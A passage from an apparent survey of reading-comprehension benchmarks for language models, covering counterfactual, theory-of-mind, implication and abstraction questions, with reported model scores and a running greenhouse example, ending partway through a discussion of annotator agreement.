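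The researchers produced 40,695 such questions by having crowdworkers draw influence graphs for 379 paragraphs. In each graph, a link from one change to another has a plus sign if the first promotes the second and a minus sign if the first prevents the second. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the answer. For example, "the wind isn't blowing" has a minus link to bigger waves, which have a plus link to more erosion. The product is minus, so the answer is "opposite".

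Most of these conditions are hypothetical. A paragraph about how erosion works does not describe a particular day, so a day without wind does not contradict it. Answering the questions also requires only the direction of an effect. A model could learn that shutting a door reduces seedling deaths without being able to tell whether any seedlings would die.

BERT, the best model in the study, answered 73.8% of the questions correctly, while people answered 96.3% correctly. BERT did much better on questions about changes to things mentioned in the paragraph (79.7%) than on questions about changes from outside it, such as a storm (56.1%). Its accuracy also fell as the chain of steps between a change and its effect grew longer.

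BERT scored highest, 89.4%, on questions where the change had no effect. These questions are a weak test of whether a model can tell what a change leaves unaffected, because Tandon and colleagues made them by borrowing changes from other paragraphs, so the change often has nothing to do with the topic. BERT got 84.2% of them right without seeing the paragraph.

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) tests the same skill by having a model rewrite a story. The model gets a five-sentence story and a replacement for its second sentence, and has to change the ending as little as possible so that the story makes sense. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape. If the new second sentence makes him a werewolf instead, the cape has to become something like a brown sweater, but his love of Halloween stays.

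Workers had to write a replacement sentence that made at least one sentence of the ending inappropriate, but the replacement does not always contradict the original sentence. In one story, Alec thinks that blocks will develop his daughter's scientific mind, and he buys her some. In the replacement, he can't afford new blocks. This contradicts the later purchase but not his belief that blocks would be good for her.

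In the human rewrite of this story, Alec makes the blocks himself, so his daughter still spells words with them and he is still happy. This keeps the text close to the original, but if Alec could not afford blocks, his daughter might well have gone without. A rule that rewards keeping the later sentences gives weight to the kind of similarity that Lewis thought should count for little.

Raters scored 100 endings from each of 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, early language models, on a three-point scale. Human rewritings averaged 2.52 for respecting the changed event, and the best model averaged 2.07. Models trained on human rewritings did worse, at 1.46 to 1.82, but stuck slightly closer to the original plot than people did, so they seem to have learned to copy. In one story, Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises and plays the game of his life. When the replacement sentence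 had him learning the guitar, a trained model wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song and ended up playing the best song of his life.

The usual automatic scores would have hidden this failure. Scores that count the words an ending shares with a human rewriting correlated slightly negatively with the raters' judgements of whether the ending respected the change. The raters agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42), so small differences between models mean little.

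### Altered facts in 2024 and 2025

Ma and colleagues test their "counterfactual" skill with 200 of the altered-fact items from Ming and colleagues, so a low score is not evidence that a model is bad at "what if" questions.

Ming and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. With the altered passages, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. The gap between GPT-4o's two scores does not measure a loss of knowledge, because the two tests count different answers as correct. A model that knew all the science and ignored every passage would score 100% without passages and 0% with the altered ones.

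Ming and colleagues argue that following the passage matters in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where a system has to answer from the documents it receives. The passage may be newer or more specific than anything the model learned in training. But a person who reads that wood is magnetic would usually want a correction. The right behaviour depends on the instructions, and those for the original items require the model to answer using only the information in the passage.

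Ma and colleagues told models only to read the passage and choose the most appropriate option, so a model could reasonably reject magnetic wood. On their 200 items, GPT-4o scored 12.0% and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 28.0%. The vaguer instruction may partly explain these scores. The way Ma and colleagues picked hard items may also have contributed, since one of the three small models they used to pick them was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o.

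## Questions about motives, feelings and beliefs

In an altered-fact passage, a model has to follow the text even where it conflicts with common knowledge. The right answer to a question about a character's beliefs can conflict with the facts in the text. Lena's brother probably thinks a broken heater killed the seedlings, so "the heater" is the right answer to a question about what he thinks killed them, even if the heater worked all night.

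Questions about characters come in three kinds:

- A motive question asks why someone acted, as in "Why did Lena blame the heater?" The answer is a goal, such as hiding her mistake.
- A reaction question asks how someone feels or responds, as in "How did Lena feel when she found the seedlings?" The passage doesn't mention her feelings, but she was very likely upset.
- A belief question asks what someone thinks is true, as in "What does her brother think killed the seedlings?"

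Motives and feelings often depend on beliefs. Lena's remark is a lie or an honest mistake depending on what she thinks happened:

| What Lena believes | Why she mentions the heater | How she probably feels |
|---|---|---|
| The open door let in the frost | To hide her mistake | Guilty, and worried that her brother will find out |
| The heater failed | To explain the loss, or to get the heater replaced | Sad or annoyed, but not guilty |

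A belief question tests whether a reader can track beliefs only if the character is wrong or ignorant about something. If Lena knows what happened to her seedlings, "What does Lena think happened to her seedlings?" has the same answer as "What happened to her seedlings?", so a model that ignores Lena gets it right. Psychologists therefore use false-belief tasks to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes the classic one, in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she doesn't know the marble has moved. Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, as in the second-order question "What does Lena think her brother thinks killed the seedlings?" If Lena knows it was the door but thinks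 her brother blames the heater, the answer is the heater.

### Explaining an action by its goal

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz and colleagues describe an explanation as a chain that starts from a root cause. In a mechanical explanation, the links are things that happened. For example, the open door let in cold air, which froze the plants. In an explanation by motive, the links are consequences that the character imagines, and the chain ends in a preference. The brother expects that driving into town will let him buy a heater and that the heater will keep the greenhouse warm, which he would prefer. His expectations and preference explain the trip even if the shop turns out to be shut.

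The necessity test for causes still works here, but it has to count beliefs as possible causes. If the heater worked all night, a failure can't have caused the brother's trip, but his belief that it had failed did, since without that belief he would have stayed at home.

The answer to a "why" question about an action isn't always a motive. Lena may have left the door open to air the greenhouse, which is a motive, or because she forgot to close it, which isn't. The passage doesn't make clear which, so an annotator has to decide what happened before labeling "Why did Lena leave the door open?"

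### Where the schemes put these questions

In QuAIL, motive questions fit best under causality, so question writers don't have to decide whether an event was deliberate. Dunietz and colleagues put motives in a separate cluster, so a tester can see whether a model misunderstands mechanical causes, such as frost, or people's motives. But many explanations involve both. For example, a full answer to "Why is there a new heater in the greenhouse?" includes the brother's goal, his belief, Lena's remark and the frost that led to them. Dunietz and colleagues accept that their clusters overlap, which matters little in a list of what a reader should understand but is awkward if each question needs one label.

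Huang and colleagues classify motives and reactions separately, so a tester can see whether a model recognises feelings but not goals. But one mental state can be both a motive and a reaction. If Lena panicked when she saw the dead plants, her panic was a reaction to the discovery and also a reason for her remark. *Possible Stories* avoids this problem by using a single "character" type, but when character questions are harder, a tester can't tell whether the difficulty comes from goals or feelings.

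*Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a list of thirteen inferences by Graesser and colleagues. The list has no separate type for beliefs and puts a character's beliefs under "state", along with the properties and locations of objects. "Was the heater working?" and "Did the brother think the heater was working?" would therefore belong to the same class, and a model could do well on many questions in that class by reporting facts, without working out what a character believes.

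QuAIL has a question type for beliefs, but it also covers feelings, so a low score may have nothing to do with false beliefs. Readers also seem unsure how much they may infer about a character's mind. When Rogers and colleagues gave two volunteers belief questions mixed with every other type, the volunteers' agreement with the question writers was 0.62. Agreement on belief questions rose to 0.85 when the volunteers saw only questions that need world knowledge, the largest rise among the five types that need it.

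Questions about characters' traits are also easy to confuse with other types. In one sample, a quarter of the questions that a trained writer had labelled as properties were about causes. "Did the door stay open because Lena was careless?" mentions a trait but is about the cause of an event, unlike "Was Lena careless?", which is only about the trait.

### Questions that fit two types

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* that questions about stories often ask what a character believes, wants, knows or feels at a particular moment. Rogers and colleagues found that such questions can fit two types, because the reader has to work out both the order of events and the character's belief. They kept the label the question's writer chose.

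The answer to "When Lena went to bed on Friday, did she think her seedlings were safe?" is probably yes, since she didn't find them dead until the next morning. A model that answers no may have put the discovery too early, or it may have the order right but credit Lena with knowledge she didn't have yet. The label doesn't distinguish these errors, but also asking "Did Lena find the dead seedlings before or after Friday night?" can. If the model answers that correctly but still gets Lena's belief wrong, the order of events is not the problem.

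"Why was Lena upset?" is a different kind of borderline case, because it gives the feeling and asks for its cause. "What did Lena feel when she saw the plants?" gives the cause and asks for the feeling. A broad definition would count both as character questions, although a reader could answer the first from a "because" clause and might have to guess the answer to the second.

### Short stories

Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared questions about minds with questions about physical causes, using Strange Stories, a psychological test from the 1990s. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks him where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully tells them the tanks are in the mountains. An explanation of his reply earns two points if it mentions that he expects them not to believe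 him, one if it mentions only that he wants to save the tanks, and none if it claims he was scared.

The test had 34 stories of this length, each with a "why" or "how" question. Eight were about minds, twelve about physical events, eight about real animals and six about invented animals. Thirty Hungarian university students with advanced English each read one of three versions: the original, one with helpful clues removed, or one with irrelevant facts added. Five models answered every version five times.

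GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students'. Both averaged at least 1.84 points out of 2 on every kind of story except those about invented animals, where the students averaged 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.43. Both did about as well on questions about minds as on questions about physical causes. GPT-3.5 and three small models did worse overall, and they scored lower on questions about minds than on questions about physical events. Removing clues lowered the three small models' scores significantly more than it lowered people's. The original stories have been in print for years, so they may have been in the models' training data, and the altered versions keep the same plots.

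Tests of beliefs about beliefs give less consistent results. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote their own test for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* and found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched adults overall and beat them on sixth-order questions. Newer models did much worse on the "certified" questions in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which are meant to prevent readers from reaching the answer through a simpler belief. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones.

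People also found the certified questions hard, averaging 33.3% in a small pilot where they could not reread the stories. On fourth-order questions, they scored 41.7% when a simpler belief could help them and 6.7% when it could not. Some earlier successes on higher-order tests may therefore have come from questions that are simpler than they look.

Readers can also show that they understand beliefs by noticing when a character knows something they had no way to know. If Lena's brother told her to shut the door next time, a careful reader would wonder how he knew it had been open. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tests this kind of understanding on stories from five genres, including romance, mystery and children's fiction. Most models performed close to chance. An extra prompt raised the best score on one task to 85%, which was still lower than the score of people who did not get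 the prompt.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tests the understanding of feelings using appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how people judge events. Under this theory, Lena feels guilty only if she judges the loss to be her fault. The benchmark pairs real personal narratives with first-person and outside readers' accounts of the emotions and the judgements behind them. Stronger models matched or beat human observers on some tasks but were worse at reasoning about judgements and recognising positive emotions. A model can therefore name the right emotion without working out why the person felt it.

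*MultivationBench* (2026) tests models on motives in stories that combine text and images. The best model answered every question correctly for only 0.80% of the stories. This measure is strict, since a model that got 80% of individual questions right, with errors spread at random, would get all ten questions about a story right only 11% of the time.

### Whole novels

In *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models use the evidence about a character that a novel provides over hundreds of pages. They built CharToM-QA, a set of 1,035 questions about beliefs, intentions, emotions and desires in 20 classic novels. The answers come from notes that readers had written in reading apps.

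For comparison with people, eight participants who held or were studying for doctorates answered 150 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each question was answered by someone who had read the novel and someone who hadn't, first with a short extract and then with about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of surrounding text. For 104 of the questions, which the researchers call indirect, the extract does not state the answer, even in other words.

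| Who answered | All questions, short extract | All questions, longer text | Indirect questions, short extract | Indirect questions, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the novel | 59.3% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% | 33.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 50.4% | 40.2% |

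Zhou and colleagues' estimate of about 21 points for the benefit of having read the novel applies only to indirect questions. Across all questions, the gap was 18 points with the short extract and 13 with the longer text. With the longer text, the best model only matched people who had never read the novel. Problems with the answer key may partly explain why even people who knew the books scored no more than 62%. When two annotators checked 100 of the readers' notes, they judged 13 open to interpretation and 7 inappropriate.

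Results on the two benchmarks built from novels also differ on which questions are hardest. *EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LitCharToM, a set of 2,539 questions that GPT-4o wrote about 20 novels. Fifteen of the 16 models did worst on beliefs, though often by only a few points. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 68.4% on beliefs and between 70.9% and 72.8% on the other three types. On the English version of CharToM-QA, GPT-4o, when shown only the extract, did best on beliefs (58.7%) and worst on intentions (52.3%). These results don't support a general claim that beliefs are harder for models than motives or feelings.

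### Tracking beliefs or recalling plots

People did better on CharToM-QA when they saw more of the text, but the three models did worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on their memory of the novels and of reviews, so that the extra text adds little. DeepSeek-R1 began by recalling relevant facts about the character's background or earlier events in 76 of 100 samples of its written reasoning. People who had read the novels also used what they remembered, so relying on memory is not a fault in itself. But the answers come from readers' comments, and a model that saw similar comments in training could repeat an interpretation without working it out.

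Testers can screen out stories a model already knows. For a study of role play, *ANIMASK* (2026) checks whether a model can identify a story from its first 300 words, fill in a missing name, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending, or recognise the title. These checks would probably exclude most classic novels. Guessing an ending typical of the genre does not count as memory, so a model may still guess a character's motives from convention in a story it has never seen. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) generates new stories and pairs questions about beliefs with questions about the facts. A model that gets both wrong may simply have lost track of events.

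Other researchers study the computation inside the model. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses simple stories in which two characters change the state of objects and may or may not see each other's changes. It reports that models link each character to an object and its state, then look back for that link when a question asks what the character believes. This is evidence that models use a systematic method, although the stories are much simpler than a novel.

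That method may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies components in Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, that detect when a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components are active for false photographs. A photograph of Lena's seedlings taken on Friday afternoon still shows living plants on Sunday, so a question about what it shows requires separating the record from reality, as does a question about what her brother thinks. The finding counts against the idea that the model only recalls the Sally story, but it leaves open whether the model also does anything specific to beliefs.

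Even a systematic method can be fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which irrelevant details of the prompt changed two small models' internal representations of a character's beliefs, while their representations of the facts stayed fairly stable. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested open models on 192 short passages in which someone moves an object and another character either sees this or doesn't. The word "thinks" in a passage's last sentence made the models more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character who had watched the move. The best model, Olmo2 13B, also made errors about the beliefs of the person who had moved the object.

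Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend borrowing from animal research, where scientists try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with understanding minds. A tester could apply this to the greenhouse passage by adding a sentence in which Lena's brother walks past on Friday night and sees the open door. "What does her brother think killed the seedlings?" should then have a different answer, probably the door, although the question still contains the word "think". A model that still answers "the heater" is probably following the wording of the question or Lena's remark rather than what her brother saw.

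## Questions about implication and abstraction

In one passage, Lena tells her brother that the heater has failed, and nothing else in the passage confirms or denies it. Whether the passage implies that the heater worked depends on what "imply" means. People use the word for at least four relations between a text and a statement. The implication type in *Possible Stories* covers both paraphrases of events and implications about them.

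| Relation | What makes it hold | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Text and statement must both be true if either one is | Lena discovered on Saturday morning that her tomato seedlings had died |
| Entailment | The statement must be true if the text is, but not the other way round | Lena's brother bought something |
| Implicature | A speaker or writer suggests the statement without asserting it | The failed heater killed the seedlings (Lena's suggestion to her brother) |
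| Likely conclusion | The facts make the statement probable, whether or not anyone meant to suggest it | The puddles outside the greenhouse froze |

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" in a lecture published in 1975. He assumed that people in a conversation cooperate, so listeners expect them to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Suppose the brother asks what happened to the seedlings and Lena replies, "The heater failed." She has not said that the failure killed them, but her reply would be irrelevant if it hadn't, so he draws that conclusion. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature. Lena could add "but that isn't what killed them", which would be odd but not contradictory. A speaker can't cancel an entailment this way, because "he bought a heater, but he bought nothing" contradicts itself.

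The passage does not entail that the heater worked, because the heater could have failed on the same night. But the writer seems to suggest that it did work. The story begins with an open door, which would be a strange detail if the heater were to blame, and the writer reports Lena's remark instead of stating that the heater had failed. A fifth sentence, "The heater had indeed failed", would cancel the suggestion without contradicting the passage.

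The facts also make it likely that the heater worked, even if the writer wasn't hinting at it. If the same facts came from an insurance form, the open door would still explain the loss, and a heater failure on the same night would be a coincidence. So the answer to the tester's question is "yes" if "imply" means suggest or make likely, and "no" if it means entail.

Changing one verb can change whether a sentence implies a statement. "Lena realised that the heater had failed" entails that it had failed, while "Lena pretended that the heater had failed" normally conveys that it hadn't. "Lena told us that the heater had failed" doesn't settle whether it had.

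### How strongly a passage supports an answer

In their survey, Rogers and colleagues treat the passage and the question as premises and each possible answer as a conclusion. They classify the inference partly by how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Questions that only require interpreting unambiguous words or numbers, such as "Did the brother buy anything?", are deductive because the reader and the question writer share the definitions, which act as extra premises. Commonsense questions, such as whether the puddles froze, are inductive.

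Paraphrase and entailment therefore belong with deduction, and likely conclusions with induction. Implicature is harder to classify but resembles abduction. To see that the writer is casting doubt on Lena's remark, a reader has to find the best explanation for the writer's choice of words.

New information can overturn an inductive conclusion but not a deductive one. Rogers and colleagues mention a test format that uses this difference, in which the reader judges whether an extra premise strengthens or weakens a conclusion. If the old heater was still warm on Saturday morning, it probably worked. If a neighbour's heater of the same model broke that week, Lena's version becomes slightly more likely. Neither fact affects the conclusion that the brother bought something.

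A yes/no format suits entailment but doesn't capture these degrees of support. One dataset in the survey, ReCO, adds "maybe" as a third answer. For the question about the heater, "maybe" or "probably" would be a better answer than "yes".

### Which way the implication runs

A question containing the word "imply" can ask for either evidence or a conclusion. One published example from *Possible Stories*, "Which answer implies Bob was pleased with his performance?", asks for evidence that Bob was pleased. "What does the ending imply about Bob?" would instead ask for a conclusion drawn from the ending. The same option can be right for one question and wrong for the other.

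An answer option may add details when it has to support a given statement, but not when it has to follow from the passage. For example, "Lena's brother bought an electric heater" is a correct answer to "Which statement implies that he bought a heater?", since an electric heater is a heater. It is a wrong answer to "What does the passage imply that he bought?", since the passage does not mention electricity.

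In *Possible Stories*, the answer options are endings, so each one adds something to the story. In one story, the Smiths take their children by boat to a new beach, where they make a friend. A question about it is which ending implies that the trip was successful. The right answer is that the Smiths decided to visit a new beach every year and made many new friends. DeBERTa-large, the strongest model in that 2022 study, chose the ending in which the children kept in touch with their friend. That ending also suggests the trip went well, so the reader has to choose the ending that supports this conclusion most strongly.

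Another question asks which ending indicates that Lydia would never be able to listen to her CD again. The best answer is that she finds a huge scratch on it, but even this doesn't entail that conclusion, because her boyfriend burned the CD and could presumably burn another. The model RoBERTa-large chose the ending in which the batteries in her player had died, which explains why the CD won't play but is easy to fix.

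The researchers also tried a program that scored how strongly the story and question together entailed each ending, then chose the ending with the highest score. It answered 23.1% of all the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. This is unsurprising, since a new ending describes events that the story leaves open, so the story can't entail it. For questions like the one about Bob, the program also tested entailment in the wrong direction, because the ending has to support the statement in the question.

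### The types in ReClor and LogiQA

Exam writers have long separated these relations. *ReClor* (2020) is a benchmark built from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools, and its question types follow the exams. Suppose Lena's brother argues, "The heater failed on Friday night, so we have to buy a new one." Four of the types would apply to his argument like this:

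| Type | What the question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | Something that must be true if his statements are | The heater did not run all through Friday night |
| Most strongly supported | Something his statements make likely | He expects more cold nights |
| Necessary assumption | Something that has to be true for his argument to work | Nobody can repair the old heater |
| Sufficient assumption | Something that would guarantee his conclusion if added | Anyone whose heater fails has to buy a new one |

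An assumption is necessary if denying it makes the argument fail. If someone can repair the old heater, the brother's conclusion no longer follows. Denying the sufficient assumption need not make the argument fail, because even if some people can repair their heaters, this one may still be beyond repair.

Like the question about Bob, the two assumption types start from a conclusion and ask for support. A model could therefore be good at drawing conclusions but bad at finding missing premises, and a single "implication" label would not distinguish the two skills. Rogers and colleagues object that many *ReClor* questions ask the reader to analyse an argument's structure, for example by identifying its conclusion, rather than to draw inferences.

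*LogiQA* (2020), which takes its questions from Chinese civil service exams, sorts them by the form of the premises instead. Its researchers labelled the 867 items of the test set by hand with five types:

- categorical reasoning, which concerns whether something belongs to a category;
- sufficient conditional reasoning, from statements of the form "If P, then Q";
- necessary conditional reasoning, from statements such as "P only if Q" or "Q whenever P";
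- disjunctive reasoning, from "either … or" statements;
- conjunctive reasoning, from "both … and" statements.

The two conditional types differ in how the premise is worded and which condition it draws attention to, but they allow the same valid inferences. For example, "If the seedlings survived, the door was shut" and "The seedlings survived only if the door was shut" are equivalent in standard logic. From either one, a reader who knows that the door was open can conclude that the seedlings died. A reader who knows that the door was shut cannot conclude that they survived, since something else could have killed them.

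*LogiQA* classifies all five types as deductive, so each question should have a definite answer. Rogers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that LogiQA was the only reading dataset they knew of devoted to deduction. Yet *LFC-DA* (2025), a study that trains models on logical formulas, describes the same questions as testing inductive reasoning. Researchers who pick benchmarks by such descriptions could easily choose one that tests the wrong kind of reasoning.

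### Recent tests of implication

Performance on these exams may depend on more than logic. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, by then an old model, on questions from *ReClor* and from LogiQA 2.0, an updated version of *LogiQA*. When they told the model to answer "without performing any logical reasoning", its scores rose slightly, from 57.3% to 59.8% on *ReClor* and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0. They conclude that knowledge from training and other kinds of reasoning contribute substantially to scores on both.

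The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The gains were about 25 and 19 questions, and the added instruction also told the model to try its best. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction may not switch off a model's logical reasoning. A better argument is that the exam questions concern familiar topics, so common sense can often rule out a wrong option.

Their own benchmark removes this help by combining unrelated everyday sentences. One of its rules would allow a passage such as "If the door is open or a man is juggling, the river is blue", which entails "If a man is juggling, the river is blue". Depending on the item, the reader has to pick the one option that follows from the passage, the one that doesn't, or a missing premise. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered 32.2% of the items correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. As expected, the instruction not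 to reason logically lowered GPT-3.5's score, but again only slightly, by 3.6 points.

Researchers still use the exam benchmarks in 2026, but not always their question-type labels. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes ReClor in a test of reasoning models but leaves its category field blank, so its data can't separate implication questions from assumption questions. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) tests models on 500 items from each of LogiQA 2.0's two formats. In one, the model picks the best of four options, and in the other it decides whether a single conclusion follows from the premises. The multiple-choice format only requires comparing the options, so a model can answer correctly without judging whether the chosen option follows.

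*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests paraphrase and entailment together. A passage lists facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the model must infer whether one person is in front of another. A second version of each passage shuffles the facts and replaces some with paraphrases, such as "Bob is behind Amy". The two versions entail the same things, so a model that understands paraphrase and entailment should answer both correctly.

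With four people in the line, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% and got both versions right in 97.0% of cases. With 1,024 people, it averaged 73.1% and got both right in only 56.8%. The newer GPT-5.4, when set to reason at length, averaged at least 99.4% on each version across lines of 4 to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the paraphrased one, but the experimenters also presented the facts differently at that length.

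Jiang and Zhai argue that a single accuracy score cannot show that a model has mastered a kind of reasoning, because the model may fail on a longer or reworded version of the same problem. Their results support this, but mostly for passages far longer than those on an exam. Their question is also always about the two ends of the line, so a model can answer correctly by noticing that nobody is in front of Amy, without following the chain from one end to the other.

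### Lessons, themes and summaries

An abstraction question asks for something more general than any event in the passage, such as its lesson, conclusion or summary, and literature teachers would add its theme. These are related to the passage in different ways:

| Kind of abstraction | Greenhouse example | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Lena lost her seedlings on a freezing night, and her brother bought a heater | Entailed |
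| Conclusion | The new heater was unnecessary | Likely |
| Theme | Covering up a mistake | None of the four, since a theme is a topic and can't be true or false |
| Lesson | Hiding a mistake can cost other people time and money | The story illustrates it but can't prove it |

A reader needs the whole passage to find the lesson. Without the first sentence, the greenhouse story is about bad luck and a helpful brother, and its lesson might be to check the heater before a frost. Without the last sentence, Lena's remark has no bad consequences for anyone. A reader needs only the second sentence to answer "What did Lena find on Saturday morning?"

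Lessons also vary in generality. "Shut the greenhouse door in winter" covers only half the story, while "Honesty is the best policy" fits many stories that have little in common with this one. In a multiple-choice item, a reader has to guess how general the tester wants the answer to be, which depends more on convention than on understanding the text.

Abstraction questions are rare in *Possible Stories*. The researchers found none among the 70 questions they labelled, though they found several elsewhere in the test set. A sample of 70 is too small to show how rare they are, because a type that made up 4% of the questions would be missing from about 6% of such samples. The format probably contributes to their rarity. The answer options are story endings, so a question writer can't offer four lessons and has to name one, then ask which ending teaches it.

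The choice of passage also affects which types of questions people write. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote 4,340 questions on passages from seven sources, without instructions to aim for any type of reasoning. The researchers labelled 980 of them. Questions about the passage as a whole or the author's attitude came more often from fiction, magazine articles and the arguments in *ReClor* than from Wikipedia. Many benchmarks take their texts from Wikipedia, so a shortage of abstraction questions may be due more to the texts than to the question writers. Numerical, logical, and spatial or temporal questions were more common in the hard subset, but abstraction questions were not. Those results are for models from 2022 and earlier.

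### Symbolism in *QuALITY*, meaning in NovelQA

Abstraction looks much more common in *QuALITY*, where more than a quarter of the sampled questions are labeled "symbolism/interpretation", partly because this label covers any question that requires going beyond what the text states. Some of these questions are about a message ("What point is being made by comparing Fight Club to the UFC?") or a literary device ("What is ironic about Earth's customer service policy?"). But the label also covers "What will happen next to Jery?", which calls for a prediction about one character, a likely conclusion rather than an abstraction.

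This type makes up 30.3% of the hard questions in the sample and 25.3% of the easy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hard questions are those that most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the text. People can apparently often guess a tone or a message from a quick look at a text.

*QuALITY* also reports that people who had read the full text judged at least a third of it necessary to answer the question in 26.1% of cases for hard questions and 21.7% for easy ones. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Readers may therefore agree on an answer but disagree about how much of the text it depends on.

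NovelQA classifies 15.9% of its questions as "meaning" questions. In 2026, *Storyline Trees* reported scores on these questions for a system that outlines a novel's themes and plotlines, then uses the outline to decide which scenes to read. With Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, the system answered 54.1% of the meaning questions correctly, compared with 67.3% for plot and 62.2% for character. A rival system that divides the book among several agents answered 44.7% of the meaning questions correctly.

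The outline of themes may not be the reason for the 9.4-point gain, because the system gained slightly more on questions about small details (10.2 points) and setting (10.4 points). Better access to the right scenes would explain all three gains. Each scene summary used to build the outline also includes a sentence on the scene's significance, so some interpretation may have happened before the model received the question.

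The scoring method may lower the model's score on questions about meaning. The model answered without seeing the options, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the answer matched the official one. This works well when the answer is a character's name, but a novel's symbols can support more than one reading, and a good reading that differs from the official answer would count as wrong.

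### The most tragic ending

Perception questions, which ask how a story strikes its reader, are an extreme case. *Possible Stories* includes "What is the most moral decision for Danielle?" and a question about which outcome would be the most tragic for Billy, the boy who wonders what a turtle dove is. Almost everyone would choose the ending in which he finds his mother dead in the bathtub. In the others, he prefers another part of the song, decides that a turtle dove is a flying turtle, or becomes a famous author.

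The question about the Smith family's trip is less clear. It asked for the most negative ending, and DeBERTa-large's choice differed from the answer key's. In one of the two endings, the children fight with each other and are happy to leave, and in the other, they never see their new friend again. A reader could defend either choice, because a fight is unpleasant but soon over, while losing a friend is a milder disappointment that lasts.

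Rogers and colleagues consider a question invalid if, among other things, people don't agree on its answer, as with the cause of the American Civil War. By that standard, the question about Billy is valid and the one about the Smiths is doubtful, even though they have the same type. The majority vote used to select questions for *Possible Stories* applies a similar standard. It tends to remove the perception questions on which readers differ most, which makes the type look more objective than it is.

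A majority vote is good evidence if the question means "Which ending would most readers find saddest?", because that is a factual question about readers. It is poor evidence if the question means "Which ending is the most moral?", because most people can be wrong about morality, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers.

A tester can avoid the problem by stating the standard in the question. The question about the most unpleasant ending for Jan has a clear answer because it mentions her fear of spiders. For the greenhouse story, readers can disagree about "Who behaved worst?" because they may not agree on whether carelessness is worse than a lie. A tester could instead ask "Whose actions cost the brother a trip into town?" This is easier to score, but it is a causal question, and the reader no longer has to judge anyone's conduct.

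## Whether people agree on a question's type

Readers can agree on an answer and still disagree about the question's type. Most would say that Lena's seedlings died between Friday evening and Saturday morning. But one annotator could label "When did the seedlings die?" temporal because it asks for a time, and another could label it causal because the reader works out the time from the frost. By contrast, any annotator would call "How long did the brother's trip take?" a duration question, but few would give the same number of minutes.

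Anyone who reports scores by question type needs annotators to agree on the types. Annotators also need to agree on the answers, because it is unfair to mark a model wrong on a question that people answer differently.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of questions to which two annotators give the same label, but it makes agreement on rare types look better than it is. Suppose two annotators sort 100 questions into causal ones and others:

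| | Second annotator: causal | Second annotator: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: causal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First annotator: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

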